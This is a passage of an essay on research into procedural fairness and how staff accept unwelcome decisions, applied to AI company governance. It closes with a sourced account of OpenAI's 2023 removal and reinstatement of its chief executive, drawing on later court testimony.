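### How much the result itself matters

Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) designed experiments in Sweden that varied the procedure and recorded separately whether each person got the result they wanted. They ran 27 main experiments, mostly with high-school students, and then a larger one with 1,001 adults. In 18 of the main experiments, participants read about an imaginary decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools. In the other nine, school classes received real money, worth $290 on average, and had to donate it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party.

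Afterwards, participants rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept and comply with the decision. The results below show how much each change affected acceptance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the experimenters varied | Effect of the change in procedure | Effect of getting the preferred result |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, rather than officials, decided on religious symbols | 0.10 | 0.40 |
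| A class could discuss its money before an expert decided | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| The organiser respected a class's vote, rather than forcing a second one | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Citizens, rather than councillors, decided on a local begging ban | 0.02 | 0.42 |

Both effects of 0.02 are too small to distinguish from zero. Across the main experiments, the researchers judged that the result consistently had about twice the effect of the procedure.

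How can this be true when so many studies find that perceived fairness goes with acceptance? The Swedish researchers found that link too, but perceived fairness depends on the result as well as the procedure. Procedure affects acceptance mainly by changing how fair the process seems, so its total effect is

(effect of procedure on perceived fairness × effect of perceived fairness on acceptance) + any direct effect.

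In the experiment on religious symbols, letting citizens decide had a total effect on acceptance of about 0.10 (0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011). Getting the preferred result had a total effect of about 0.40 (0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323), which combines a large direct effect with a smaller one from making the process seem fairer. The link between perceived fairness and acceptance (0.378) is strong, but letting citizens decide improved perceived fairness only modestly. In 25 of the 27 main experiments, people who got the result they wanted thought the process fairer.

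In the arbitration studies, Lind and colleagues found that much or all of the effect of litigants' opinions of the award on whether they accepted it passed through their judgement of the procedure. But a litigant who liked the award may have called the hearing fair for that reason and then accepted the award. Perceived fairness would then have predicted acceptance even if a better hearing would have changed few decisions.

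People who lose a decision may also fail to notice that anyone listened to them. In separate research on how politicians respond to the public, Esaiasson and co-authors found that listening and explaining won more acceptance than following majority opinion, but only if people believed that politicians had paid attention. Those who lost found this hard to believe. A safety committee could spend a week hearing a product team's objections and still leave the team convinced that the committee had decided beforehand.

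Procedure still matters despite these findings. The largest effect of procedure in the table came from an organiser who overrode a vote and made the class vote again, which suggests that plain rigging does more harm than a missing discussion. The Swedish experiments also concerned single decisions that affected many people at once, whereas the litigants were reacting to rulings in their own cases. When a board dismisses a chief executive, it rules on one person, but for everyone else in the company the dismissal is more like a change of policy. Giving the chief executive a hearing, which the law in some places requires before a dismissal, may do little to make the decision acceptable to a thousand employees who were not heard.

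Reviewing earlier research, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) note in *An integrative framework* that people's satisfaction with a result depends more on whether the result seems fair, while their opinion of the institution depends more on its procedures. A safety committee that rules on every new model may therefore benefit for years from a reputation for fair procedures. A board that removes a chief executive once has much less opportunity to benefit, unless it has already earned the trust of staff through earlier decisions.

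### When staff think the result is a moral matter

Fair procedures are least likely to win people over when they think only one result is morally acceptable. Psychologists call such a commitment a moral mandate. Mullen and Nadler describe it in *Moral spillovers* as a strong attitude that a person sees as rooted in core moral values. An engineer who wants a model released because she believes patients will die if it is delayed has a moral mandate, whereas one who wants it released because her shares would rise has only a strong preference.

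Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen studied moral mandates during a bitter dispute over Elián González, a Cuban boy. Fishermen rescued him off Florida in November 1999, after his mother drowned on the way to the United States. Relatives in Miami wanted to keep him there, while his father wanted him back in Cuba. Federal agents seized him from the relatives' house in April 2000, and he went home with his father in June. Skitka and Mullen surveyed Americans before the raid, after it and again after the boy's return, so they had a record of how fair people thought the process was before anyone knew the outcome.

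If Tyler's account applied, people who had thought the authorities fair beforehand should have been readier to accept a result they disliked. Instead, people with strong moral convictions about where the boy belonged judged the result by whether it matched those convictions. Jaime Napier and Tyler later reanalysed the data and argued that procedure still mattered. Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended their conclusion in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*, writing that earlier views of the procedure had "surprisingly little or no effect" on these judgements. They conceded that those views sometimes predicted how fair people thought the procedure was afterwards, even among people with a moral stake in the result. The dispute concerns one unusually emotional case, but experiments also support Skitka and Mullen's conclusion. Skitka and Houston (2001), in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*,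 gave people newspaper accounts of a murder trial that varied the procedure, the verdict and what readers knew about the defendant's guilt. Readers who felt that justice required a particular verdict thought the outcome fair only if they got that verdict. Procedure influenced readers who had no clear idea of the right result.

Moral convictions can also make people find fault with a procedure they had previously ignored. Mullen (2006) compared newspaper editorials written before and after a controversial verdict and found that they discussed the trial's procedures only after the verdict, although there had been possible grounds for concern earlier. If staff denounce a board's process just after the board removes their leader, their complaints may be accurate, but they might not have raised them had they liked the decision.

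This makes it hard to predict from a staff survey whether employees will accept an unwelcome ruling. Skitka (2002) found that people with moral mandates on abortion, civil rights or immigration rated political institutions about as fair as others did, as long as those institutions posed no obvious threat to their position. Employees may likewise say in a survey that they trust the board's procedures, then reject the first decision that offends their convictions.

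Many people join AI companies because they believe the technology could do great good or great harm, so moral mandates are probably common among their staff. Some may think it wrong to release a risky model, while others may think it wrong to remove the chief executive who they believe makes the mission possible. These convictions can either strengthen or threaten support for a safety intervention. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may support a hold even if the committee imposed it without consulting anyone.

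Moral mandates also make it harder to tell whether legitimacy or self-interest explains how staff respond to a decision. Outcome favourability includes any reason for preferring a result, so staff who reject a fair decision because they dislike the result may be acting on principle rather than out of self-interest. They may even give up money to oppose the decision, and a pay rise might not satisfy them.

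In Granovetter's model, these employees would probably be among the first to sign a protest letter. To persuade them, a board would probably have to show that its decision serves the mission they care about, which means explaining its evidence as well as listening to theirs.

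## Explanations and unwelcome decisions at work

Courts usually hear the people they rule on, but employers often cut pay or change rules without hearing from employees first. Research on fairness at work therefore also covers how managers reach, announce and explain their decisions. This research is closer to an AI company's situation than research on courts is, and a few of the studies recorded what employees did as well as what they said.

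### What makes a decision at work seem fair

Thibaut and Walker had concentrated on whether people could present their own case. Around 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal extended the theory to settings such as workplaces and proposed six criteria a procedure should meet for people to see it as fair. These are consistency, freedom from bias, accuracy, a way to correct mistakes, representation of the views of the groups affected, and compliance with ordinary moral standards. A rule that AI researchers must run their experiments under automatic monitoring would fail the last criterion if the monitoring involved secretly reading private messages.

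A board could satisfy all six and still announce its decision in a curt message with no reasons. Robert Bies and Joseph Moag pointed out in 1986 that people also judge how decision-makers treat them while carrying out a procedure. Later researchers divided this judgment into whether decision-makers treat people with respect and whether they give honest, adequate reasons.

Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, pooled 183 studies to test how these elements relate to people's overall ratings of a procedure's fairness. The chance to present one's case accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in ratings. Leventhal's criteria added 21 percentage points, and respectful treatment and reasons together added another 6, mostly because of respect. But people also rate a procedure as fairer when they think the result is fair. After the researchers controlled for this,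 Leventhal's criteria and respectful treatment were still clearly linked to perceived fairness, while the chance to present one's case and the reasons given had almost no independent link.

Some of this is overlap, since representation is a form of voice. Still, it suggests that a safety committee gains little from giving staff a hearing if they think its members are biased or its test results are poor.

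### A pay cut explained well and badly

The best-known experiment on explanations at work began when an American manufacturer lost two large contracts and decided to cut pay by 15 per cent for ten weeks at two of its plants instead of laying anyone off. Greenberg helped plan a different announcement for each plant, with the announcements assigned at random, and describes the experiment in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990). A third plant, where the company did not need to cut pay, served as a comparison.

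| | Cut explained well | Cut explained badly | No cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who announced it | The company president | A vice president | – |
| Length of meeting | About 90 minutes | About 15 minutes | – |
| What staff heard | Regret, charts of the company's cash flow, a promise that the cut would prevent layoffs, an hour of answers | That the lost contracts made the cut necessary, and answers to one or two questions | – |
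| Stock that disappeared during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Employees with complete data | 55 | 30 | 58 |

The company measured theft by the share of tools and supplies that it couldn't account for through sales, waste or normal use. The three plants had similar theft rates before the pay cut and after it ended. At the plant where workers were badly informed, the 12 people who resigned made up 23 per cent of the remaining workforce. Workers there also felt much more underpaid during the cut than before, whereas those who heard the president did not feel significantly more underpaid.

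The plants differed greatly in behaviour that hurt the company. But only two plants were randomly assigned, so the experiment in effect compares one plant with another. Greenberg acknowledges that the plants may have differed in some unknown way, such as how far workers tolerated stealing. The two announcements also differed in several ways, including the speaker's rank, so nobody can tell whether the information, the sympathy or the president's presence made the difference.

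The better explanation may also have changed how workers saw the decision itself. Only the president told them that the cut would prevent layoffs, and a pay cut looks better when workers compare it with losing their jobs instead of with full pay. A safety committee that puts a model's release on hold could similarly tell the product team what it expects to happen if the company releases the model now, such as a public failure and a forced withdrawal. The hold would then be easier to accept, partly because it would seem less of a loss.

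### A smoking ban as a model for a safety rule

A workplace smoking ban resembles a safety rule for AI researchers because managers impose it to prevent harm, everyone has to obey it, and most of the burden falls on a minority. In Greenberg (1994), *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban*, 732 clerical workers at a financial services company heard one of several announcements of a new ban. The announcements varied in the amount of information about why the ban was needed and in the concern expressed for the people it would affect. Thorough information and a sensitive tone each made workers more willing to accept the ban, and the two together had a larger effect than either alone.

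Heavy smokers accepted the ban least, and their acceptance depended most on how managers presented it, according to the summary of the study by Brockner and Wiesenfeld. At an AI company, their counterparts would be the researchers who use the most computing power, since monitoring slows their experiments most. Executives who have time for only a few proper conversations about a new rule should probably have them with those researchers rather than with staff who will hardly notice it.

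Workers filled in the questionnaire immediately after the announcement, so their answers show their first reactions, not whether they obeyed the ban. Rodell and Colquitt (2009) followed a different smoking ban for longer. Employees' expectations about its fairness helped predict how fair they found it three months after it began. At that point, employees who felt they had been treated respectfully supported the ban more, according to someone close to them. This is better evidence of lasting support, although the study did not randomly assign how respectfully employees were treated.

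The analogy has a weakness. By the 1990s most office workers knew that smoking was harmful and lacked the expertise to dispute it. AI researchers may know as much about the risk as the people who set the rule, so "thorough information" would have to withstand their criticism.

### Dismissals and the people who watch them

In 2000 Allan Lind, Jerald Greenberg and two colleagues published a study of nearly 1,000 people who had recently lost their jobs, examining why some claimed wrongful dismissal. Brockner (2006), in *Why it's so hard to be fair*, used such findings to persuade managers that fairness saves money. Of the former employees who thought the dismissal process very fair, 1 per cent sued, compared with 17 per cent of those who thought it very unfair. Brockner calculated that 16 fewer lawsuits for every 100 dismissals, at $80,000 each in legal fees, would save $1.28 million.

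That calculation is right only if fair treatment caused the whole difference. But someone suing an employer has a reason to remember the dismissal as unfair, and employers who treat people badly on the last day may also have had weaker grounds for dismissing them. The study is still useful here because a lawsuit is an attempt to make the employer pay for a decision or undo it, which is a stronger response than a low score on a questionnaire.

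When a board removes a chief executive, the reaction of the remaining staff may matter more than a lawsuit. Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe a survey of 597 shop employees who had kept their jobs during layoffs. Employees who received a clear explanation of the layoffs were more committed to the company and had less intention of leaving. The link was stronger among those who expected the company to take poor care of them if it laid them off too. People evidently treat a colleague's dismissal as information about their own future, and staff whom a departing chief executive recruited or protected would have particular reason to do so.

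When middle managers think a decision was handled unfairly, their staff can be affected too. In Wiesenfeld, Brockner and Thibault (2000), *Procedural fairness, managers' self-esteem, and managerial behaviors following a layoff*, managers who thought the procedures less fair were less likely to report doing what staff need from a manager in times of change. Lower self-esteem among these managers helped to explain the link. Staff who worked for the less effective managers took a more negative view of their immediate surroundings. A board could lose support this way if it explains its decision only to all staff at once, and not separately to the managers who will have to answer questions about it.

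### Why the process matters most when the result is bad

The heavy smokers and the anxious shop employees fit a wider pattern. Brockner and Wiesenfeld examined 45 independent samples, from layoffs, arbitration hearings, pay freezes and laboratory tasks, and found that a fair process usually made more difference to people who had received a bad result. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of fairness depends on how good the result was.

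Suppose people rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they are to go along with a decision. The numbers in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| | Unfair process | Fair process | Gain from a fair process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good result | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad result | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Loss from a bad result | 5 | 3 | |

The interaction is the difference between the two gains, (5 − 2) − (8 − 7) = 2. A fair process restores much of the goodwill of people who did not get what they wanted, but matters little to those who did.

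This is compatible with the Swedish finding that the result has about twice the effect of the process. Averaged over the table, a good result adds four points and a fair process adds two. People who lost after a fair process are still less willing (5) than people who won after an unfair one (7). So a fair process can greatly increase support for a safety intervention among the staff the intervention hurts and still leave many of them opposed.

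Several theories could explain the pattern, and they share the idea that people start looking for reasons when something bad or unexpected happens. According to the psychologist Robert Folger, people resent a result when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure gives them no good justification for the one they got. Another possible explanation is self-interest, because people put up with a loss today if a fair procedure makes them expect better results later. The self-interest explanation fits a committee's repeated rulings on new models better than it fits the removal of a leader.

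The pattern is common but not universal. Brockner and Wiesenfeld list several studies that found no interaction and a few that found the reverse. They did not calculate the interaction's average size because the studies measured different reactions. In some questionnaires, the pattern may also arise because people who got a good result already give scores near the top of the scale, which leaves a fair process little room to raise them.

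### Adequate explanations, excuses and justifications

The vice president who announced the pay cut did explain it, by mentioning the lost contracts, but the explanation was poor. Researchers therefore distinguish between giving an explanation and giving an adequate one, which listeners find clear, detailed enough and believable. Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003), in *To justify or excuse?*, combined 54 independent samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more when the result was bad, which matches the interaction.

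Whether an explanation seems adequate depends on the listener. An engineer who hates a decision may call any explanation of it inadequate, so a link between perceived adequacy and acceptance doesn't prove that a better explanation would have led that engineer to accept the decision.

The content of the explanation matters too. Shaw and colleagues found that excuses worked better than justifications. An excuse admits that a decision does harm but denies that the decision-maker was fully responsible, as when a manager says that a new law left the company no choice. A justification accepts responsibility and argues that the decision was right, usually because it serves a larger purpose.

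This is awkward for people making safety interventions, because most interventions are deliberate choices. A board that removes a chief executive it considers reckless can only justify the decision. A safety committee is in a better position if it published a risk threshold before the tests and the model then exceeded it. The committee can truthfully say that it acted because of the test result, not its members' opinion of the team. It would still have to justify the threshold, but it could do so before anyone knew whose model would exceed it.

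An invented excuse would be dishonest, and staff with access to the evidence might recognize it as false. Even a true excuse may not help if managers deliver it badly. *Explanations*, a study of customers after service failures, found that excuses and apologies satisfied them more than justifications did, but only when customers thought the explanation was of high quality. This suggests that an AI company restricting a customer's account should avoid vague references to policy.

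Explanations do not always make a measurable difference. In a survey of 353 people who had lost their jobs in layoffs, Konovsky et al. found that how management had made the decision predicted whether people would recommend their old employer and whether they wanted the government to regulate layoffs. Management's explanations predicted neither. By contrast, *Perceived fairness of layoffs among individuals who have been laid off*, which followed people over time, stressed the importance of receiving an explanation. Both studies are surveys, so neither settles the matter, but a good explanation is unlikely to win acceptance for a decision that people think management made badly.

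### When a fair process backfires

Most experiments find that having a say makes people more satisfied, and Colquitt and colleagues call this one of the most replicated findings in the field. Folger found an exception in the 1970s, which became known as the frustration effect. In a 1979 experiment by him and his colleagues, people who stated their case and then received a poor result could end up more dissatisfied than people who had no say, if they learned that their peers also thought the result unfair. Having a say had raised their hopes, and their peers' agreement suggested that the decision-maker had ignored a good argument.

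AI companies readily meet these conditions. Suppose a board consults its senior researchers about a chief executive, acts against their advice and gives no sign of having considered it. Within an hour, the researchers can learn over internal chat that they all gave the same advice. The consultation would then have given them a shared grievance and, in Granovetter's terms, might lower their thresholds for joining a protest.

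Leaders may reduce the danger by showing that they are listening. Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe an experiment with 109 middle and senior managers in 20 teams, who advised a leader on a business strategy. Some leaders showed they were following by taking notes and restating what members had said, and others did not. Leaders then either adopted or rejected the team's preference. The researchers measured how fair members thought the procedure was, their commitment to the decision, trust in the leader and attachment to the team. On at least some of these measures, the leader's attention mattered more when the leader rejected the team's advice. A board that is going to overrule its staff therefore has more reason to write down their arguments and answer them than a board that is going to agree.

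A process that seems unfair can also do the most damage among an organisation's most loyal members. Joel Brockner, Tom Tyler and Rochelle Cooper-Schneider reported this in 1992, in an article subtitled "The higher they are, the harder they fall". When people thought an institution had treated them unfairly, those who had been strongly committed to it reacted more sharply than the others, who had expected less of it and had less to lose.

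This is a particular problem for mission guardians, whose natural supporters are the employees who joined because they believed in the company's purpose and trusted its unusual structure to protect it. If the board removes a leader in a way these employees think is underhand, it may turn them into opponents, while colleagues who came for the salary may not mind. Hirschman similarly argues that loyal members are the most inclined to stay and fight.

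People can be hurt by a process even when everyone accepts it as fair. Someone who fails a fair test can't blame the test, as they could if it were biased. Brockner, Wiesenfeld and Diekmann argue in *Towards a "Fairer" Conception of Process Fairness* that more fairness is not always better, partly because it can prevent people from feeling good about themselves. A committee that holds back a model after a scrupulous review may therefore leave the team demoralised about its own work. The committee should say clearly that the hold concerns the model's risks and not the team's competence, without making the review any less careful.

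### From private reactions to a reversed decision

Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) pooled 493 independent samples in a second and larger review, *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later*. The table shows the correlations between four kinds of perceived fairness and employees' attitudes and behaviour, adjusted for imprecise measurement. Zero means no link, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The row for withdrawal (absence, leaving or intending to leave) comes from the 2001 review because the 2013 review did not cover it. The procedure figure in that row also includes some studies of reasons and treatment.

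| | Fair result | Fair procedure | Adequate reasons | Respectful treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the organisation | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Commitment to the organisation | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Job performance | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Harmful acts such as theft or sabotage | −0.26 | −0.28 | −0.29 | −0.24 |
| Withdrawal (2001 review) | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.24 | −0.02 |

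The links with attitudes are about twice as strong as those with performance or harmful acts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that it accounts for, so fair procedure accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences in trust (0.63²) but only 8 per cent of those in harmful acts (0.28²). The attitude figures are probably too high as estimates of cause and effect, because an employee who is happy with the company will rate it highly for both fairness and trust. Results also varied widely. The middle 80 per cent of the estimated correlations between fair procedure and harmful acts ran from −0.47 to −0.09.

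Withdrawal matters most here because an exit threat is a threat to withdraw. When Colquitt and colleagues considered all four kinds of fairness together, the fairness of the result had the strongest link with withdrawal. This gives some support to the rival explanation that people decide whether to leave mainly by what they got, but it isn't decisive because a result can seem fair to someone it harms.

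Greenberg's two field experiments are more than 30 years old and come from non-union American factories and offices, where staff had far less bargaining power than AI researchers have, so the results may not apply to AI labs. His laboratory experiment with 102 students gives his main finding some support, because the students stole most when the experimenter both underpaid them and treated them unfairly. But *Correlates of Employee Theft*, a survey at 18 fast-food restaurants, linked the theft that employees had seen to unfair procedures and not to poor treatment or unfair pay.

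Published and unpublished studies gave similar results in the 2013 review, which is reassuring about publication bias. But the search for unpublished work covered conference papers and would have missed studies that researchers abandoned. Brockner and Bobocel (2024) call the field's findings "highly reliable". That seems right for the link between fairness and attitudes, which hundreds of samples confirm. The evidence on what employees do after a single harsh decision is much less certain, because much of it comes from a few studies.

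Nearly all of this research also concerns individual reactions. *Fair Process* (Kim and Mauborgne, 2003) describes something closer to collective resistance at a company it calls Elco. Managers at its Chester plant introduced a new manufacturing system without consulting employees or explaining why it was needed. Rumours of layoffs spread, fights broke out and quality fell. At the High Park plant, managers held regular meetings and asked employees to help design the system, and the resistance they had expected never came. This is a story written for managers, not an experiment, and Elco's managers had already learned from their mistakes at Chester by the time they reached High Park.

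None of these studies measured whether employees got a decision reversed, and Granovetter's model implies that average reactions are a poor predictor of whether they will. At the plant in Greenberg's study where employees were badly informed, twelve people resigned separately, and the pay cut still lasted its full ten weeks.

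## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

At OpenAI in November 2023, almost the entire staff threatened to leave together, and the decision they opposed lasted five days.

Much of the detail about those days came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused the company and its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Several people who took part in the removal testified under oath. The judge dismissed the case on 18 May 2026 because Musk had filed it too late, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury, which was only advisory, did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). The testimony is evidence about what happened, but the court never decided whether the directors were right to remove Altman.

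The witnesses also had interests to protect. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, valued his shares in the company at about $7 billion, according to CTech, and had since founded a competitor. The former directors and Altman were defending their own conduct.

### A year of doubts and a quick vote

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chair. The other three were independent directors with no shares in the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

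Sutskever said in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left. He then took his concerns to the three independent directors, who asked him for supporting evidence.

Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo alleging that Altman consistently lied, undermined his executives and set them against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that the two had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would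 find a way to make the discussions go away.

The independent directors also had complaints. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the whole board had voiced extreme concern that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without telling it. Robertson, Lopatto and Field reported both accounts in The Verge's running coverage of the trial. McCauley listed complaints from senior managers, lies and resistance to oversight, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

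*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove a director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting.

### Two interim chiefs in three days

Altman learned of his dismissal on a video call at about noon on Friday 17 November, five to ten minutes before it took effect. Sutskever told Brockman within half an hour. Soon afterwards, OpenAI (2023) announced publicly that, after a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours,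 as did three senior researchers. At an all-staff meeting, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had no warning either. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had to leave a meeting to hear the news and never got a clear explanation, according to Parameter. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reports that Nadella said "Surprises are bad" that week and called for changes to OpenAI's governance. Within 24 hours Microsoft had a fallback plan to take in OpenAI's leaders and much of its staff, according to The American Bazaar.

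Fortune (2023) reports that the company blamed the dismissal on a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. Over the weekend it told employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. McCauley testified that directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup". If those reports were true, the people employees knew best were giving them a more vivid explanation than the board's vague one.

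The directors also looked for a way to run the company without Altman. Sutskever testified that they spoke that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were more open to it. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The board seems to have begun this search only after the dismissal, when its position was already getting weaker.

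On Sunday 19 November, Altman came to the company's headquarters to negotiate, wearing a visitor's badge. By then Murati, whom the board had chosen to replace him, was working to bring him back. Field describes 78 text messages that she and Altman exchanged between that evening and Monday morning. In one, Altman said that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to broker and that they needed to prepare a "plan b". Murati reported that the directors had explained all their reasons to her and would not change their minds.

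That night the board told staff that Altman would not return. It replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video streaming site Twitch. It said in a statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company.

Hours later, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research unit at Microsoft. He told the court that he had wanted to reassure customers and to stop the pair from founding a company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. The offer also gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go together, under the same leaders and at a supplier that already had the computing power. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the whole team, so that researchers would not leave for Google or Musk.

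### The staff letter

The staff letter appeared on Monday 20 November, and WIRED printed it in full in *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023). The signatories wrote that the removal process had jeopardised their work, that the directors were incompetent and had negotiated in bad faith, and that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations despite many requests. They also objected that the board had replaced Murati after two days.

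The employees demanded that every director resign, that Altman and Brockman return, and that two independent directors join the board, such as the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former director Will Hurd. Otherwise, they threatened to move to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone. The threat was slightly ambiguous, because they wrote that they "may choose to resign" and, two sentences later, that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met their demands.

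Press reports differ on how many people signed, mainly because reporters counted at different times. The table draws on the WIRED report, Field's article, Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, Silicon Republic, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

| When | Signatures | Share of about 770 staff | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
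| Monday, when the letter first appeared | About 500 | 65% | Engadget |
| Monday, names on the published copy | 599 | 78% | Silicon Republic |
| Monday, total when that copy was in circulation | About 700 | 91% | Silicon Republic |
| Monday, 5:10 pm Eastern time | 738 | 96% | WIRED |
| End of Monday | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |
| "Within days" | More than 750 | At least 97% | Field |

The figures are consistent with a total that rose all day while the published list lagged behind. Some accounts give 745 signatures, which would fit late on Monday. None of these numbers was audited, and the Associated Press could not confirm that all the signatures came from employees (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

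About two-thirds of the staff had already signed the letter when the first reports appeared, so the published counts leave out the early signatures, which would have revealed the most about people's thresholds. Before the letter came out, the board had given few reasons for the removal, Microsoft had made its offer, and Murati had signed first, all of which lower thresholds in Granovetter's model. Staff also had money at stake in a planned share sale. Because all these influences were at work within three days, the speed of the signing can't show which mattered most.

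Two of the signatories, Murati and Sutskever, already had the evidence that the others were asking for, and neither signed out of a belief that Altman was blameless. Murati had supplied the screenshots, and she stood by her criticisms of Altman in her deposition. Sutskever had written the memo. He posted on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and later testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

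Other employees who signed may also have had mixed views. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. If she is right, some people signed for the reasons Kuran described, and the 97 per cent figure overstates how many thought the removal was wrong. Nobody ran an anonymous survey that week, so the true share is unknown.

### Whether the company's destruction could serve its mission

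The signatories also accused the board of telling executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed the substance of this under oath. He said that at a meeting after the removal, executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying, in even more direct terms, that it would be consistent.

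Toner's answer is defensible as a description of a director's duty. OpenAI's nonprofit existed to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and its directors could honestly believe that the company's survival might one day conflict with that purpose. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but that his answer at the time was definitely no. The executives were asking about a company with about 770 employees, and they took Toner's remark as a sign that the board was willing to lose it. By Monday, the letter cited the remark as a reason for the board to resign.

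The remark might have strengthened the board's bargaining position. A threat to destroy a company has little effect on directors who don't regard its destruction as a loss. Murati warned Altman by text that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. Microsoft's offer weakened that position, because the staff could now continue the same research under Altman, outside the control of a nonprofit board.

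### The support that Murati withheld

According to Field, Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati did not understand that she had a pivotal part to play in legitimising it herself. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also described her as passive after the removal, with no interest in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had been a significant factor.

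Toner has a point about how legitimacy spreads. The directors had legal authority, but most employees barely knew them. Murati had worked at OpenAI for five years and led its research, product and safety work. If she had told staff that some of the board's evidence came from her, they would have learned that the evidence existed and that someone they trusted took it seriously. Instead, her name at the top of the letter suggested to them that she saw no good reason for the board's decision.

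Murati, by contrast, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", that it had not been transparent, and that the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. She said her own concerns about Altman were entirely about management, and she had raised some of them in a 2022 document that she apparently shared with him. She could have had serious complaints about Altman without wanting the board to dismiss him overnight, but Sutskever's evidence that he and Murati had long discussed a removal makes it harder to see her as a bystander.

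Either way, the directors took a large risk by announcing that they expected a "seamless transition" under Murati, evidently without a firm commitment from her to defend the decision in public. If she would serve only once others saw the decision as legitimate, and they were looking to her before judging it, each would be waiting for the other. The directors could have found this out by asking her before the vote what she would tell the staff.

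### The return and the WilmerHale review

Three directors were still resisting at the end of Monday. On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Altman returned as chief executive the next day. The staff did not get all they had asked for. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, but D'Angelo stayed. Taylor became chair and the economist Lawrence Summers joined, but Hurd did not. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats at first, and Altman agreed to an investigation. On 30 November Taylor (2023) wrote that the board would focus on stabilising the company and improving its governance.

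A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings that is only a few paragraphs long.

According to the summary, a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to his removal. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their statement of 17 November accurately described their decision and reasons. But they had acted on a shortened timetable, without giving key stakeholders advance notice, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. They believed that removing him would ease the company's management problems and did not expect it to cause instability. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

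A committee of the new board commissioned the review. That board took office as part of the deal for Altman's return, so the committee had an interest in finding that his return was justified. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and some of them favour the old board. Sutskever also testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. But outsiders can't check the summary against the evidence. Zilis testified that her biggest worry about the episode was that WilmerHale had not, in her view, shared with the public what really happened.

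Altman's return did not resolve the original complaints. Murati testified that her problems with him continued, including his slow decisions and habit of telling people what they wanted to hear.

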